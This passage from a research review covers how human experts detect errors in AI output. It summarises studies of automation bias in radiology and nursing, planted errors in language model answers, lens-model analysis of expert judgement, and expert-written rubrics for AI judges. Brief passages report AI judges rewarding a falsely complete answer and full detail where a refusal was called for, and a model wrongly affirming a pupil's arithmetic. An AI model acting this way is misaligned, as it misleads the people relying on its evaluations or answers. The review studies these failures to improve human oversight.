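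People can also learn to recognise the signal without a written description. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 people with no medical background over nine sessions. After each image, the trainees learned only its category. Twelve of the 15 improved on every kind of abnormal mammogram, including those with no visible abnormality, but much of the improvement had gone a week later. In chick sexing, a short instruction was enough to pass on a cue that experts found hard to explain. Nobody had such an instruction for these mammograms, but labelled examples partly made up for its absence.

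### When the machine answers first

In the experiments so far, people judged the material without help from an AI model. But someone checking a model's work has often seen its answer before forming their own. This can lead to automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated system's information over human expertise even when the system is wrong. According to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, automated information can also change how people scan a display and make them cross-check less often.

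In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

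Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied a similar problem in nursing. They use a method called Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with an AI system when it does well, when it does moderately and when it does badly. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and they describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases. They worked under four conditions:

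- no AI help
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the notes

In every condition, participants could see each patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others.

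Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These figures compare the change in concern with how well participants could tell the two kinds of patient apart without AI. They are not percentages of correct answers, so a fall can exceed 100%.

Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their rating for an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the drop equals the whole gap. Their judgement is then 100% worse, and they see that patient as no more urgent than a typical patient without an emergency. If their judgement is 120% worse, the rating falls by 3.6 points to 3.4, and the emergency patient seems less urgent than a typical patient without an emergency.

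Bad predictions hurt more than good ones helped, but the scale may explain part of the difference, since a rating of 7 can rise by only 3 points but fall by 7. The percentages also describe only the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the AI helped or harmed on average, which would depend on how often it was badly wrong.

The most important result for elicitation is that participants often failed to use knowledge they had. Morey and colleagues report that some cases were easy for participants working alone but difficult for the algorithm. When the same cases came with misleading predictions, participants consistently confused emergencies with non-emergencies. The AI notes did not prevent these errors. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed the notes even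 when they did not support it.

Morey and colleagues say that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong. They believe that the AI changed how participants thought, and that neither a lack of effort nor a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI explains the results. The concern ratings alone can't settle this, because a participant who had stopped thinking and one who had reinterpreted the vital signs could give the same rating.

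The study is also less informative about experts than its size suggests, because most participants were undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how well experience protects people. Morey and colleagues argue that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but experience did help in Dratsch's experiment.

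### Planted errors in language model answers

Language models usually explain their answers, which gives people more to check but can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people from finance, healthcare and other professions 15 answers to critical-thinking test questions. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a reader could in principle find the error by checking whether the two agreed.

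The researchers estimated how often people judged the answers correctly at each length. Here the same estimates appear as hit and false alarm rates.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | Correct answers rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

When answers were short, people were no more likely to reject wrong ones than correct ones. They did best with medium-length answers but still accepted almost half of the wrong ones. Because the researchers planted the errors, the model's age matters less for these results than for the scientists' experience with Mixtral.

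The apparent advantage of medium length is much less certain. The researchers sorted the 15 answers into three groups by length rather than showing people the same answer at different lengths. The seven wrong answers were therefore spread across three groups, so one unusually easy question could make a whole group look better. The participants were also not subject experts, because the test measures general reasoning. Specialists would probably do better in their own field, although a persuasive explanation might mislead them too.

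Asking people to question an answer can help, depending on what they are asked to consider. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before drafting, the AI produced a plan of the steps it would take. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without making the task feel harder. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants found the question about changing a step more helpful. People are evidently not very good at telling what improved their checking, which is another reason to measure a checklist's effect and not just ask users whether they like it.

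General warnings have been less effective. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to wrong AI answers. In one, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe a particular false claim. Explanations can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources tends to reduce reliance on incorrect answers, probably because it makes them easier to check.

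Descriptions of where a model tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three fields. A pharmacist's observation that a system often omits the starting dose of a drug could help colleagues in the same way, if someone has checked it. Blanchard and colleagues caution that there is still little such evidence.

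### When experts do catch errors

Experts do not always accept an AI's suggestions, as the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment showed. They could check the suggestion against the mammogram, which the AI had not produced.

Intensive care staff described a similar check in interviews for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*. If a heart monitor signals a dangerous rhythm while the patient is brushing their teeth, they know the movement probably caused the alarm. The staff were describing their ordinary practice, and the study did not test them with planted errors.

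The participants in Morey and colleagues' study also had independent evidence, including vital signs and laboratory results, but the misleading predictions still swayed them. So experts must not only have independent evidence but also use it before the AI's answer affects how they interpret it.

### Why the order matters for elicitation

An interviewer who shows an expert a scan and an AI report together may never learn which cues the expert dismissed because of the report. If a nurse sees "low risk" and decides that a rising heart rate is harmless, she will not mention it as a warning sign. Careful questions afterwards are unlikely to bring it up, because she never doubted the rating. She may even give good reasons for agreeing with the AI, which an interviewer could record as expert knowledge.

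It would be safer to have the expert judge the case first. A study of AI-written radiology reports could work like this:

1. The radiologist looks at the scan without the report and records a quick rating of how abnormal it seems.
2. She examines it properly and writes down her findings and how sure she is of each.
3. She reads the AI report and marks anything that seems wrong before explaining why.
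4. The interviewer asks about the cues behind each mark, and about any earlier finding that she has now dropped.

The fourth step would show where the report had changed her mind, and the researchers could check whether the change was an improvement. Before reading a language model's answer to a question, the expert could note what a good answer should contain. She would then notice omissions more easily, because she would not be relying on the answer to remind her what belonged in it.

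The evidence for this order is mostly indirect. Morey and colleagues compared judgements with and without AI help, but did not test whether making a judgement first protects people from a misleading prediction. In Project Phoenix, weather forecasters did better when they formed their own picture without most of the model output. This is consistent with the order, but the project did not involve language models. Ghosh and colleagues mention delaying the AI's recommendation as one existing way to make people think harder. They also describe earlier research in which the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating.

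Asking experts to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer takes time, and it can't bring out every cue. Nobody would think of "basilar ganglia" before reading the Med-Gemini report, because the phrase exists only in the AI's output. Researchers could measure what experts miss in each order by randomly assigning them to see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement, with the same planted errors in both groups. They would also need to include plenty of correct outputs, since experts who have already committed to an answer might be quicker to reject a correct output.

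## Inferring experts' cues from their decisions

Researchers can infer which cues an expert uses without asking the expert. They record many of the expert's judgements, list the features of each case, and calculate which features best predict the decisions. This method can reveal cues that the expert can't name or would name wrongly. Psychologists have used it since the 1950s, but none of their studies described here was about AI errors.

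### The lens model

Most of this research uses the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. It assumes that people often cannot observe what they want to know and must judge it from cues that are each only partly reliable. Researchers can use the same cues to predict the truth, then compare the weight an expert gives each cue with the weight that cue has in the prediction.

Suppose a pharmacist reads 200 AI-written discharge summaries and rates each from 0 to 10 for how serious its errors seem. Researchers record five cues for every summary, such as the number of medicines and whether each dose change has a date. A panel then checks the summaries against the patients' records and scores how serious the errors really are. The researchers use one linear regression to find the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the pharmacist's ratings, and another to find the weighted sum that comes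 closest to the panel's scores. The weights from the first regression are a simple model of the pharmacist's judgment.

The lens model equation shows what her accuracy depends on:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Every symbol is a correlation, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Symbol | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Accuracy: how closely the pharmacist's ratings follow the panel's scores | To be calculated |
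| R_e | Predictability: how well the weighted cues predict the panel's scores | 0.8 |
| R_s | Consistency: how well the weighted cues predict the pharmacist's ratings | 0.75 |
| G | Matching: how closely the predictions of the two regressions agree | 0.9 |
| C | How closely the parts that the two regressions fail to predict agree | 0.1 |

With these values, the part of her accuracy that comes from the listed cues is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. The rest is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.66, or about 0.04, so her accuracy is about 0.58.

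Suppose the hospital replaces her ratings with the simple model's. The model applies her weights the same way every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is G R_e = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The model is much more accurate than the pharmacist, although the researchers built it from her ratings, without the panel's scores.

The copy is more accurate than the pharmacist because it applies her cues consistently. When she is tired or distracted, she may give a 4 to a summary that she would have given a 7 in the morning, and this kind of variation can only make her less accurate. The copy also leaves out anything she knows that the five cues do not cover. In this example, consistency raises the copy's accuracy by 0.18, and losing her extra knowledge lowers it by 0.04. C would have to be above about 0.45 for the pharmacist to be more accurate than her copy.

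C is the most interesting part of the equation for finding tacit knowledge. A positive C means that when the pharmacist rates a summary as worse than her usual weights predict, the summary tends to be worse than the cues predict. Either she is using a cue that the researchers did not list, or she is combining the listed cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot represent, for example by giving weight to a low apixaban dose only in the first week of treatment. C does not show which explanation is right, but an interviewer could ask her about the summaries where she was correct and her rating was furthest from what her usual weights predict.

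A C of zero is harder to interpret. She might be using no other cues, or she might be using one that is unrelated to errors, which would lower her consistency without raising C.

### How often the copy wins

The best-known test, *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The psychologists' accuracy averaged 0.28, and the models that copied them averaged 0.31. The difference is small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

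A model fitted to a poor judge's decisions is usually inaccurate too. The least accurate psychologist scored 0.14 and the model of that psychologist scored 0.16, while the most accurate psychologist scored 0.39. A model also reproduces any mistaken belief that the expert applies consistently, because regression fits consistent mistakes and consistent knowledge in the same way.

The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, which was better than a model of a typical psychologist. Modelling this average did not improve accuracy further, presumably because averaging had already cancelled out most of the individual inconsistencies. A hospital might therefore gain more from averaging several pharmacists' ratings of the same summaries than from modelling one pharmacist, but all of them would have to read every summary.

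Later reviews found the same general pattern. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 tasks and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of their judgments. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little.

The average C was 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. This suggests that experts know more that the researchers' lists leave out, but part of the difference may come from the kind of task rather than from expertise, because many papers on laboratory experiments did not report C and Karelaia and Hogarth counted it as zero in those cases. They considered this reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the data.

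C was also higher when people had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers gave them a list of values (0.03). The models' advantage was smaller when people had to find the cues, and smaller for people with more expertise. A specialist reading a report written by a language model also has to find the cues, so a simple model that copies a radiologist's or pharmacist's judgments may do less well than the averages suggest.

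Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, reviewed only realistic tasks in which people got no feedback. Models of judges were again more accurate overall than the judges themselves, although most of the gains were below 0.1. They found no clear evidence that the result depended on expertise. In one of the studies, ten clinicians estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests and were more accurate than their models by 0.14 to 0.17. Five students also beat their own models, by 0.19, so the clinicians' advantage may not reflect tacit expert knowledge.

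### When stated and fitted weights disagree

Researchers can also ask experts how much weight they give each cue and compare the answers with the regression weights. The two often differ. In a 1971 review of this research, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people tend to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. The studies that Rasmussen summarised, in which experts named more cues than they used, are consistent with this conclusion.

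In Goldberg's study, simple weighted sums of the questionnaire scales predicted the diagnosis at least as well as the psychologists did. The psychologists believed that the scales had to be read as patterns, in which the meaning of one score depends on the others, but weighted sums ignore such patterns.

A simple model can predict an expert's judgements very well without working the way the expert does, so such a model's success does not show that the psychologists were wrong about their own thinking. Goldberg describes an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson taught people to judge objects by size, shape and colour, using a rule in which the cues interacted. One person's judgements reached an accuracy of 0.84. A weighted sum fitted to those judgements reached 0.89, even though the rule was not a weighted sum.

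Fitted weights can also mislead when cues are correlated. Older patients tend to take more medicines, so if the pharmacist is more suspicious of long medicine lists, a regression may attribute some of that effect to age. Weights can also mislead when a cue hardly varies. If only one of the 200 summaries recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic, the regression will give allergies little weight, although the pharmacist would reject any such summary at once. Her own statement is the better guide in that case.

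Regression therefore cannot settle whether people can report the causes of their judgements. A disagreement between the two sets of weights still shows which cue to test. Researchers could give the pharmacist two summaries that differ only in the patient's age and see whether her rating changes.

Telling experts their fitted weights may not help them much either. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people's judgement improved when they were told how the cues related to the truth, but not when they were told how they themselves weighted the cues. A pharmacist would probably learn more from a list of the features that accompany errors than from a description of her own weighting.

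### Letting a language model read the decisions

A regression can only weigh cues that someone has already listed and turned into numbers, which is practical for 11 questionnaire scores but difficult for a page of text. A language model can read the text and the expert's decision, then describe the cues that seem to have guided the expert. The main test of this approach comes from mathematics tutoring and builds on an earlier CTA project.

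Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, worked with four experienced mathematics teachers for several months. They used online chats in which a novice tutor had told a primary-school pupil that an answer was wrong. Two of the teachers rewrote the tutors' replies and met a researcher regularly to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. From these discussions came a framework with three steps, which the other two teachers then tried out:

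1. Decide what kind of error the pupil made, such as a guess or a careless slip.
2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.
3. Identify the intention behind the strategy, such as motivating the pupil or diagnosing the mistake.

Each step has a menu of 7 to 11 options. Teachers used the framework to write new replies for a set of 700 chats.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the framework helped language models. Teachers who did not know each reply's source rated how much they preferred it to the novice tutor's original, on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4 scored 0.54 without help and 0.95 when given the options an expert had chosen for that chat. When GPT-4 chose the options itself, it scored 1.02, so it could benefit from the framework without an expert. Random options lowered its score to 0.32. The experts' own replies scored 1.26.

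Here, knowledge from a CTA transferred to a language model, and people judged the results. But the study did not compare the CTA's steps with another sensible set, so GPT-4 might have improved nearly as much with any instructions that made it consider the pupil's mistake before replying. The benefit also varied by model. The older GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when it chose its own options than when it had no framework.

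*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used the same chats to compare the framework with steps that a model inferred from the experts' behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 chats, each with the novice's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it ten times to extract the decisions that experts make before responding. A typical version has eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with praise.

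GPT-4o also wrote two other kinds of guidance. The first was based only on the model's existing knowledge of teaching, without any chats. The second was based on the chats but had to have exactly three steps, like the teachers' framework.

The researchers tested each kind of guidance twice. In the first test, GPT-4o used the guidance to reply to pupils' mistakes in 122 chats that it had not seen while writing the steps, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second test, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each replied to five mistakes. Most of these people first read one kind of guidance. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers calculated how far they fell short of an expert's replies to the same mistakes.

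| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's replies over no guidance | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Teachers' framework from CTA | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the chats | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, inferred from the chats | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the chats, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The steps inferred from the chats did best in both tests. Compared with the teachers' framework, they improved GPT-4o's replies by 0.246 points and reduced the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points. Both differences were statistically significant. With the limit of three steps, the advantage over the framework shrank by more than a third in GPT-4o's replies and disappeared in the novices' replies. Neither of the other two kinds of model-written guidance was significantly better than the framework.

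### Whether the model found what the teachers could not say

Cho and colleagues regard these results as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. They think the teachers' behaviour contained knowledge that the interviews had missed, and that GPT-4o put it into words. The inferred steps seem to be better guidance than the framework, but a simpler explanation fits the details at least as well.

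The inferred steps' advantage over the framework was mostly in caring. In the novices' replies, the steps reduced the gap in caring by 0.818 points more than the framework did, but the difference in usefulness was not significant. In GPT-4o's replies, the advantage was 0.448 points for caring and 0.170 points for usefulness, though the usefulness result narrowly missed significance.

The teachers' framework does cover caring, but "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student" are only two options on long menus. The inferred steps turn the same advice into an instruction to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which a novice can follow without thinking. Cho and colleagues suggest this explanation, and found that about 60% of the replies written with these steps opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the steps produced without the chats.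 If this is the reason, the teachers could have closed much of the gap by rewriting their menus as instructions.

Opening with praise is also a doubtful sign of expertise. The novice tutors on this platform used stock phrases like "good try" to tell pupils they were wrong. Wang and colleagues found many phrases appreciating the pupil's effort in GPT-4's replies without the framework, and considered them superficial.

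The strongest counterevidence comes from a comparison with general tutoring tips from two university websites. The steps GPT-4o inferred scored no higher than these tips overall, but they scored higher than both sets on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points. GPT-4o therefore produced something more helpful for teaching mathematics than general advice to be kind and patient. It is less clear how much of that advantage came from the experts' replies rather than from what GPT-4o already knew.

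GPT-4o wrote clearly better steps when it was given the chats than when it was not. Cho and colleagues also found that one to three chats were not enough, and that the quality of the replies levelled off once the model was given many more. But when they repeated the first test with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steps written with and without the chats did not differ significantly, and both kinds outscored the experts. The newer models may already have learned enough about teaching that 320 examples add little. Or they may have been trained on the chats, which became public in 2023, just after GPT-4o's training data ended.

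The result was the opposite for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, whose inferred steps were no better than no guidance and significantly worse than the teachers' framework. This method would therefore require a fairly capable model, but experts may be less necessary as models become more capable.

The scoring by GPT-4o is another weakness. Cho and colleagues had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 replies and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. The rank correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the scores are less dependable for usefulness, which matters most to learning. The 40 replies also came from every condition, including those written by experts and novices, so agreement across them does not show that people would notice a quarter-point difference between two kinds of guidance.

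GPT-4o also rated its own replies 0.675 points higher than the experts' when it used the inferred steps. In the earlier study, human judges had preferred the experts' replies to GPT-4's in every condition. The newer model may have been better, but Cho and colleagues had also changed the definition of usefulness to penalise replies that gave away the answer, which the experts had no reason to avoid when they wrote theirs. A preference for its own style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, gave broadly the same results when it scored the replies. Neither study measured whether pupils learned more.

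Finally, the comparison did not fully separate what experts say from what they do. The teachers had picked an error type, a strategy and an intention before writing each reply, so GPT-4o was learning from behaviour that the framework had already shaped. The framework is also only one product of one CTA. The version that Cho and colleagues supplied leaves out the original paper's examples of each option, and its menus suit a researcher labelling chats better than a beginner who needs to know what to write. A CDM interview about a difficult pupil, or a short guide based on one, might have done better or worse.

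Even if the two methods were equally good, inferring the steps would have a large practical advantage. The teachers' framework took months of meetings, whereas GPT-4o inferred the steps from just a file of past replies. Many organisations already have similar records.

### What a study of error detection would need

Nobody in these tutoring studies had to work out whether an answer was wrong. Wang and colleagues found the chats by searching for phrases that tutors used to mark a mistake, so the data would not include wrong answers that tutors had accepted. The data do include a few correct answers that tutors marked as mistakes. In one chat, a pupil described area, with some misspellings, as the space inside something. The tutor marked this as a mistake, but the expert praised the answer.

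The errors would not always have been easy for a model to detect. When a pupil answered that 15 − 6 was 11, GPT-4 without the framework congratulated the pupil and said the answer was correct.

A similar study of error detection would need a record of the outputs that experts passed as well as those they rejected. Suppose a pharmacist rejects 50 of 1,000 discharge summaries, and 45 of the 50 mention kidney disease. A model given only the rejected summaries might identify mentions of kidney disease as a cue for rejection. But if 855 of the 950 she passed also mention it, the share is 90% in both groups, and a mention of kidney disease does not help predict her decision.

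The most informative passed outputs are those that closely resemble a rejected one. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that the way to find a rule's limits is to pair a case where it worked with a similar case where it failed, and look for the one thing that changed. They have not tested the method, but it suits this problem well. For example, the pharmacist might review two summaries that both prescribe apixaban at 5 mg twice a day for a new clot, passing the one for a patient on the tenth day of treatment and rejecting the one for a patient on the third. A model comparing the two would have a good chance of finding the cue.

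Researchers would also need to know which outputs were wrong. Otherwise, any summary the pharmacist passed would count as correct, and the model would learn to miss the same errors she did. Researchers could plant errors or have a panel check the outputs against the patients' records. They should also show her some outputs twice to measure how much of her behaviour is inconsistency that no cue could explain.

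Once researchers know whether each output is right or wrong for a large enough set, they could skip the pharmacist's decisions and look directly for features that predict errors. Goldberg recommended this wherever the correct answers are available, with experts suggesting new cues to try. In that study, a simple formula based on patients' actual diagnoses scored 0.44, better than any of the 29 psychologists. Copying experts makes most sense when their decisions are plentiful and the correct answers are hard to check, as they would be for a hospital whose supplier keeps replacing the model. Researchers would need the correct answers to test the method, but a hospital could then use it without them.

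A fair test would have a checker review new outputs under four conditions: with no guidance, with a list the model wrote from its own knowledge, with a list the model inferred from the experts' decisions, and with a list from interviews with the same experts. The lists should match in length and style so that differences in wording aren't mistaken for differences in knowledge. Scoring would be simpler than in the tutoring studies, because the researchers could count hits and false alarms instead of judging how caring a reply was.

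## Tests that give experts' criteria to AI judges

Researchers first tried to put experts' knowledge into machines on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems from if-then rules. One of the best known, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. Its developers at Stanford University interviewed specialists to produce several hundred rules, and in one blind comparison outside experts rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's doctors. But the interviews were slow and had to be done again for every new field, a problem that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The systems also lacked the intelligence that Polanyi thought a pupil needs to understand instructions, so they could do little with cases their rules did not cover.

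A language model can fill in much of what an expert leaves out. For example, a pharmacist can write "The starting dose is right for a new clot" without explaining what a clot is or where a discharge summary gives the dose. It is still unclear how much she has to supply, and whether a model could have written the criterion without her.

### How an AI judge uses a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is among the largest collections of expert criteria for language models. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the model's next reply. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. An AI judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points.

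Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, reproduces the rubric for a message from someone in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. It has nine positive criteria, worth 75 points in total, and five that each subtract 10. Some of them, shortened, are:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises working with the staff to arrange immediate transport to an emergency facility | 10 |
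| Mentions serious warning signs, such as heavy bleeding | 9 |
| Suggests massaging the uterus, cold packs and salty water for heavy bleeding after the birth | 7 |
| Advises measures that a person in labour could never carry out alone, such as the McRoberts manoeuvre | −10 |
| Advises unverified treatments, such as inhaling steam from boiled herbs for a fever | −10 |

Suppose a reply meets five positive criteria worth 46 points but loses 10 points for recommending the McRoberts manoeuvre. It scores (46 − 10) / 75, or 48%. The manoeuvre, in which helpers press the mother's thighs towards her abdomen, is a standard way to free a baby's shoulder. The physician noticed that it was no use to the person asking, even though recommending it makes a reply look well informed.

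Experts' rubrics have flaws too. One gives seven points for saying that light pressure may help in a long labour, but deducts ten for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

### Human criteria against a model's own

Writing criteria for every question takes so much of experts' time that many developers have the judge write its own. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well this works, using 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had marked the better answer. The questions cover general chat, coding, science and mathematics, following instructions, and safety.

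Nine annotators, some of them doctoral students in computer science, wrote the human rubrics. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no items. For each one, two annotators wrote separate drafts without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined them. The judges then picked the better answer in each pair under three conditions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
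|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Most judges were right about 58% of the time with their own rubrics and about 85% with human ones. The judge and the procedure stayed the same, so the difference comes from the criteria. The difference was about as large for strong judges as for weak ones.

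Giving AI judges more chances to write good criteria did not make them more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sample 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics also made almost no difference. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% when it used only two randomly chosen items from each human rubric.

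In one case, the model's criteria failed to question the premise of a request. A user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to the form used by MongoDB and to "handle all the cases", which nobody can realistically do in one short program. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and state which cases it covered. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and treated "all the cases" as a normal requirement, so the judge rejected the honest answer as incomplete and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover everything. The NASA scientist who asked about a crash system in normal running had objected to a similar failure.

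The models did worst on safety. With rubrics written by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose correctly only 25% to 29% of the time, compared with about 90% with human rubrics. For a request that called for a refusal, one model-written rubric rewarded an answer for supplying every detail the user wanted.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of rubric item by item. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human items, and more than half of the models' own items matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues count these as hallucinations, which is harsh, because the annotators may not have chosen every sensible criterion. Their better evidence is a test in which two people judged 100 of the pairs. The people were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. So the models' criteria misled people as well, although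 nobody measured how well the two would have done without a rubric.

### Why the gap may be smaller in practice

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a judge. They kept a pair if the question had complicated requirements, if the final answer could hide flaws in the reasoning, or if the worse answer had a superficial advantage, such as sounding more confident or being at least 1.5 times as long. That is why DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric, which is worse than chance. Errors that look better than the truth are important, but the 27-point gap probably overstates how much human criteria would help with a typical batch of outputs.

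The annotators also wrote their rubrics from the question alone. This kept them from tailoring the criteria to the answers, but it excluded any cue that appears only in an answer, like "basilar ganglia". The test therefore measures how well people can say what a good answer needs, which is only part of what experts know about errors. The annotators knew about coding, science and evaluating language models, while a physician or pharmacist would have a different kind of knowledge.

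The human rubrics had one small advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested some of them on other model answers to check that they separated good answers from bad ones, but do not describe doing the same for the models' rubrics.

The other limitation is that even the newest judges were several releases behind the leading models by December 2026, so Zhang and colleagues' results cannot show whether the leading models would write better criteria.

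### The errors that human criteria leave

With human rubrics, AI judges were still wrong about 15% of the time. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, Gemini was right 83% of the time and the people 92%. Roughly half of Gemini's errors seem to come from how it applied the criteria. The rest are on pairs that people also got wrong, perhaps because the rubric did not determine which answer was better or because the original choice of the better answer was debatable. This split is approximate because it is based on only two people and 100 pairs.

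Some of the misapplied criteria are easy to recognise. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the judge chose the one that met more of the remaining items. When two answers met every item, a judge made up an extra consideration to break the tie.

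The pharmacist could prevent some of this by marking which items are essential and saying how to handle ties. HealthBench's points serve a similar purpose, though enough good suggestions can still offset a dangerous one in a reply's score.

### Reusing old criteria

If experts cannot write criteria for every question, a model might adapt the ones they have already written. Dhole's method, RubricRAG, finds earlier questions similar to the new one and shows the model their rubrics as examples. Dhole tested it on HealthBench with Qwen3-14B, a small model from 2025, and measured how closely scores from the model's rubrics followed scores from the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random examples, and 0.50 to 0.55 with examples from similar questions.

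Part of that gain may come from fixing scoring errors rather than from medical knowledge. In the rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote without examples for the person in labour, five of the ten criteria subtract points for good behaviour, including one that takes away four points if the reply "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". With examples, only one criterion had this mistake. A current model would be unlikely to need 20 physician-written rubrics to avoid it.

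*From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, November 2026) argues that similar questions are often the wrong place to look for grading criteria. Suppose a user wants a hotel for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The rubric for another hotel question might set a limit of $300 a night, which would be wrong here. A rubric for a restaurant booking might contain the useful idea of checking that the total includes the service charge.

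The RubricDuo system therefore sorts old criteria by what they check, such as staying within a budget. For a new question, it first drafts a rubric using similar questions and a list of relevant checks. Then, for each criterion in the draft, it looks for old criteria that make the same check, whatever their subject.

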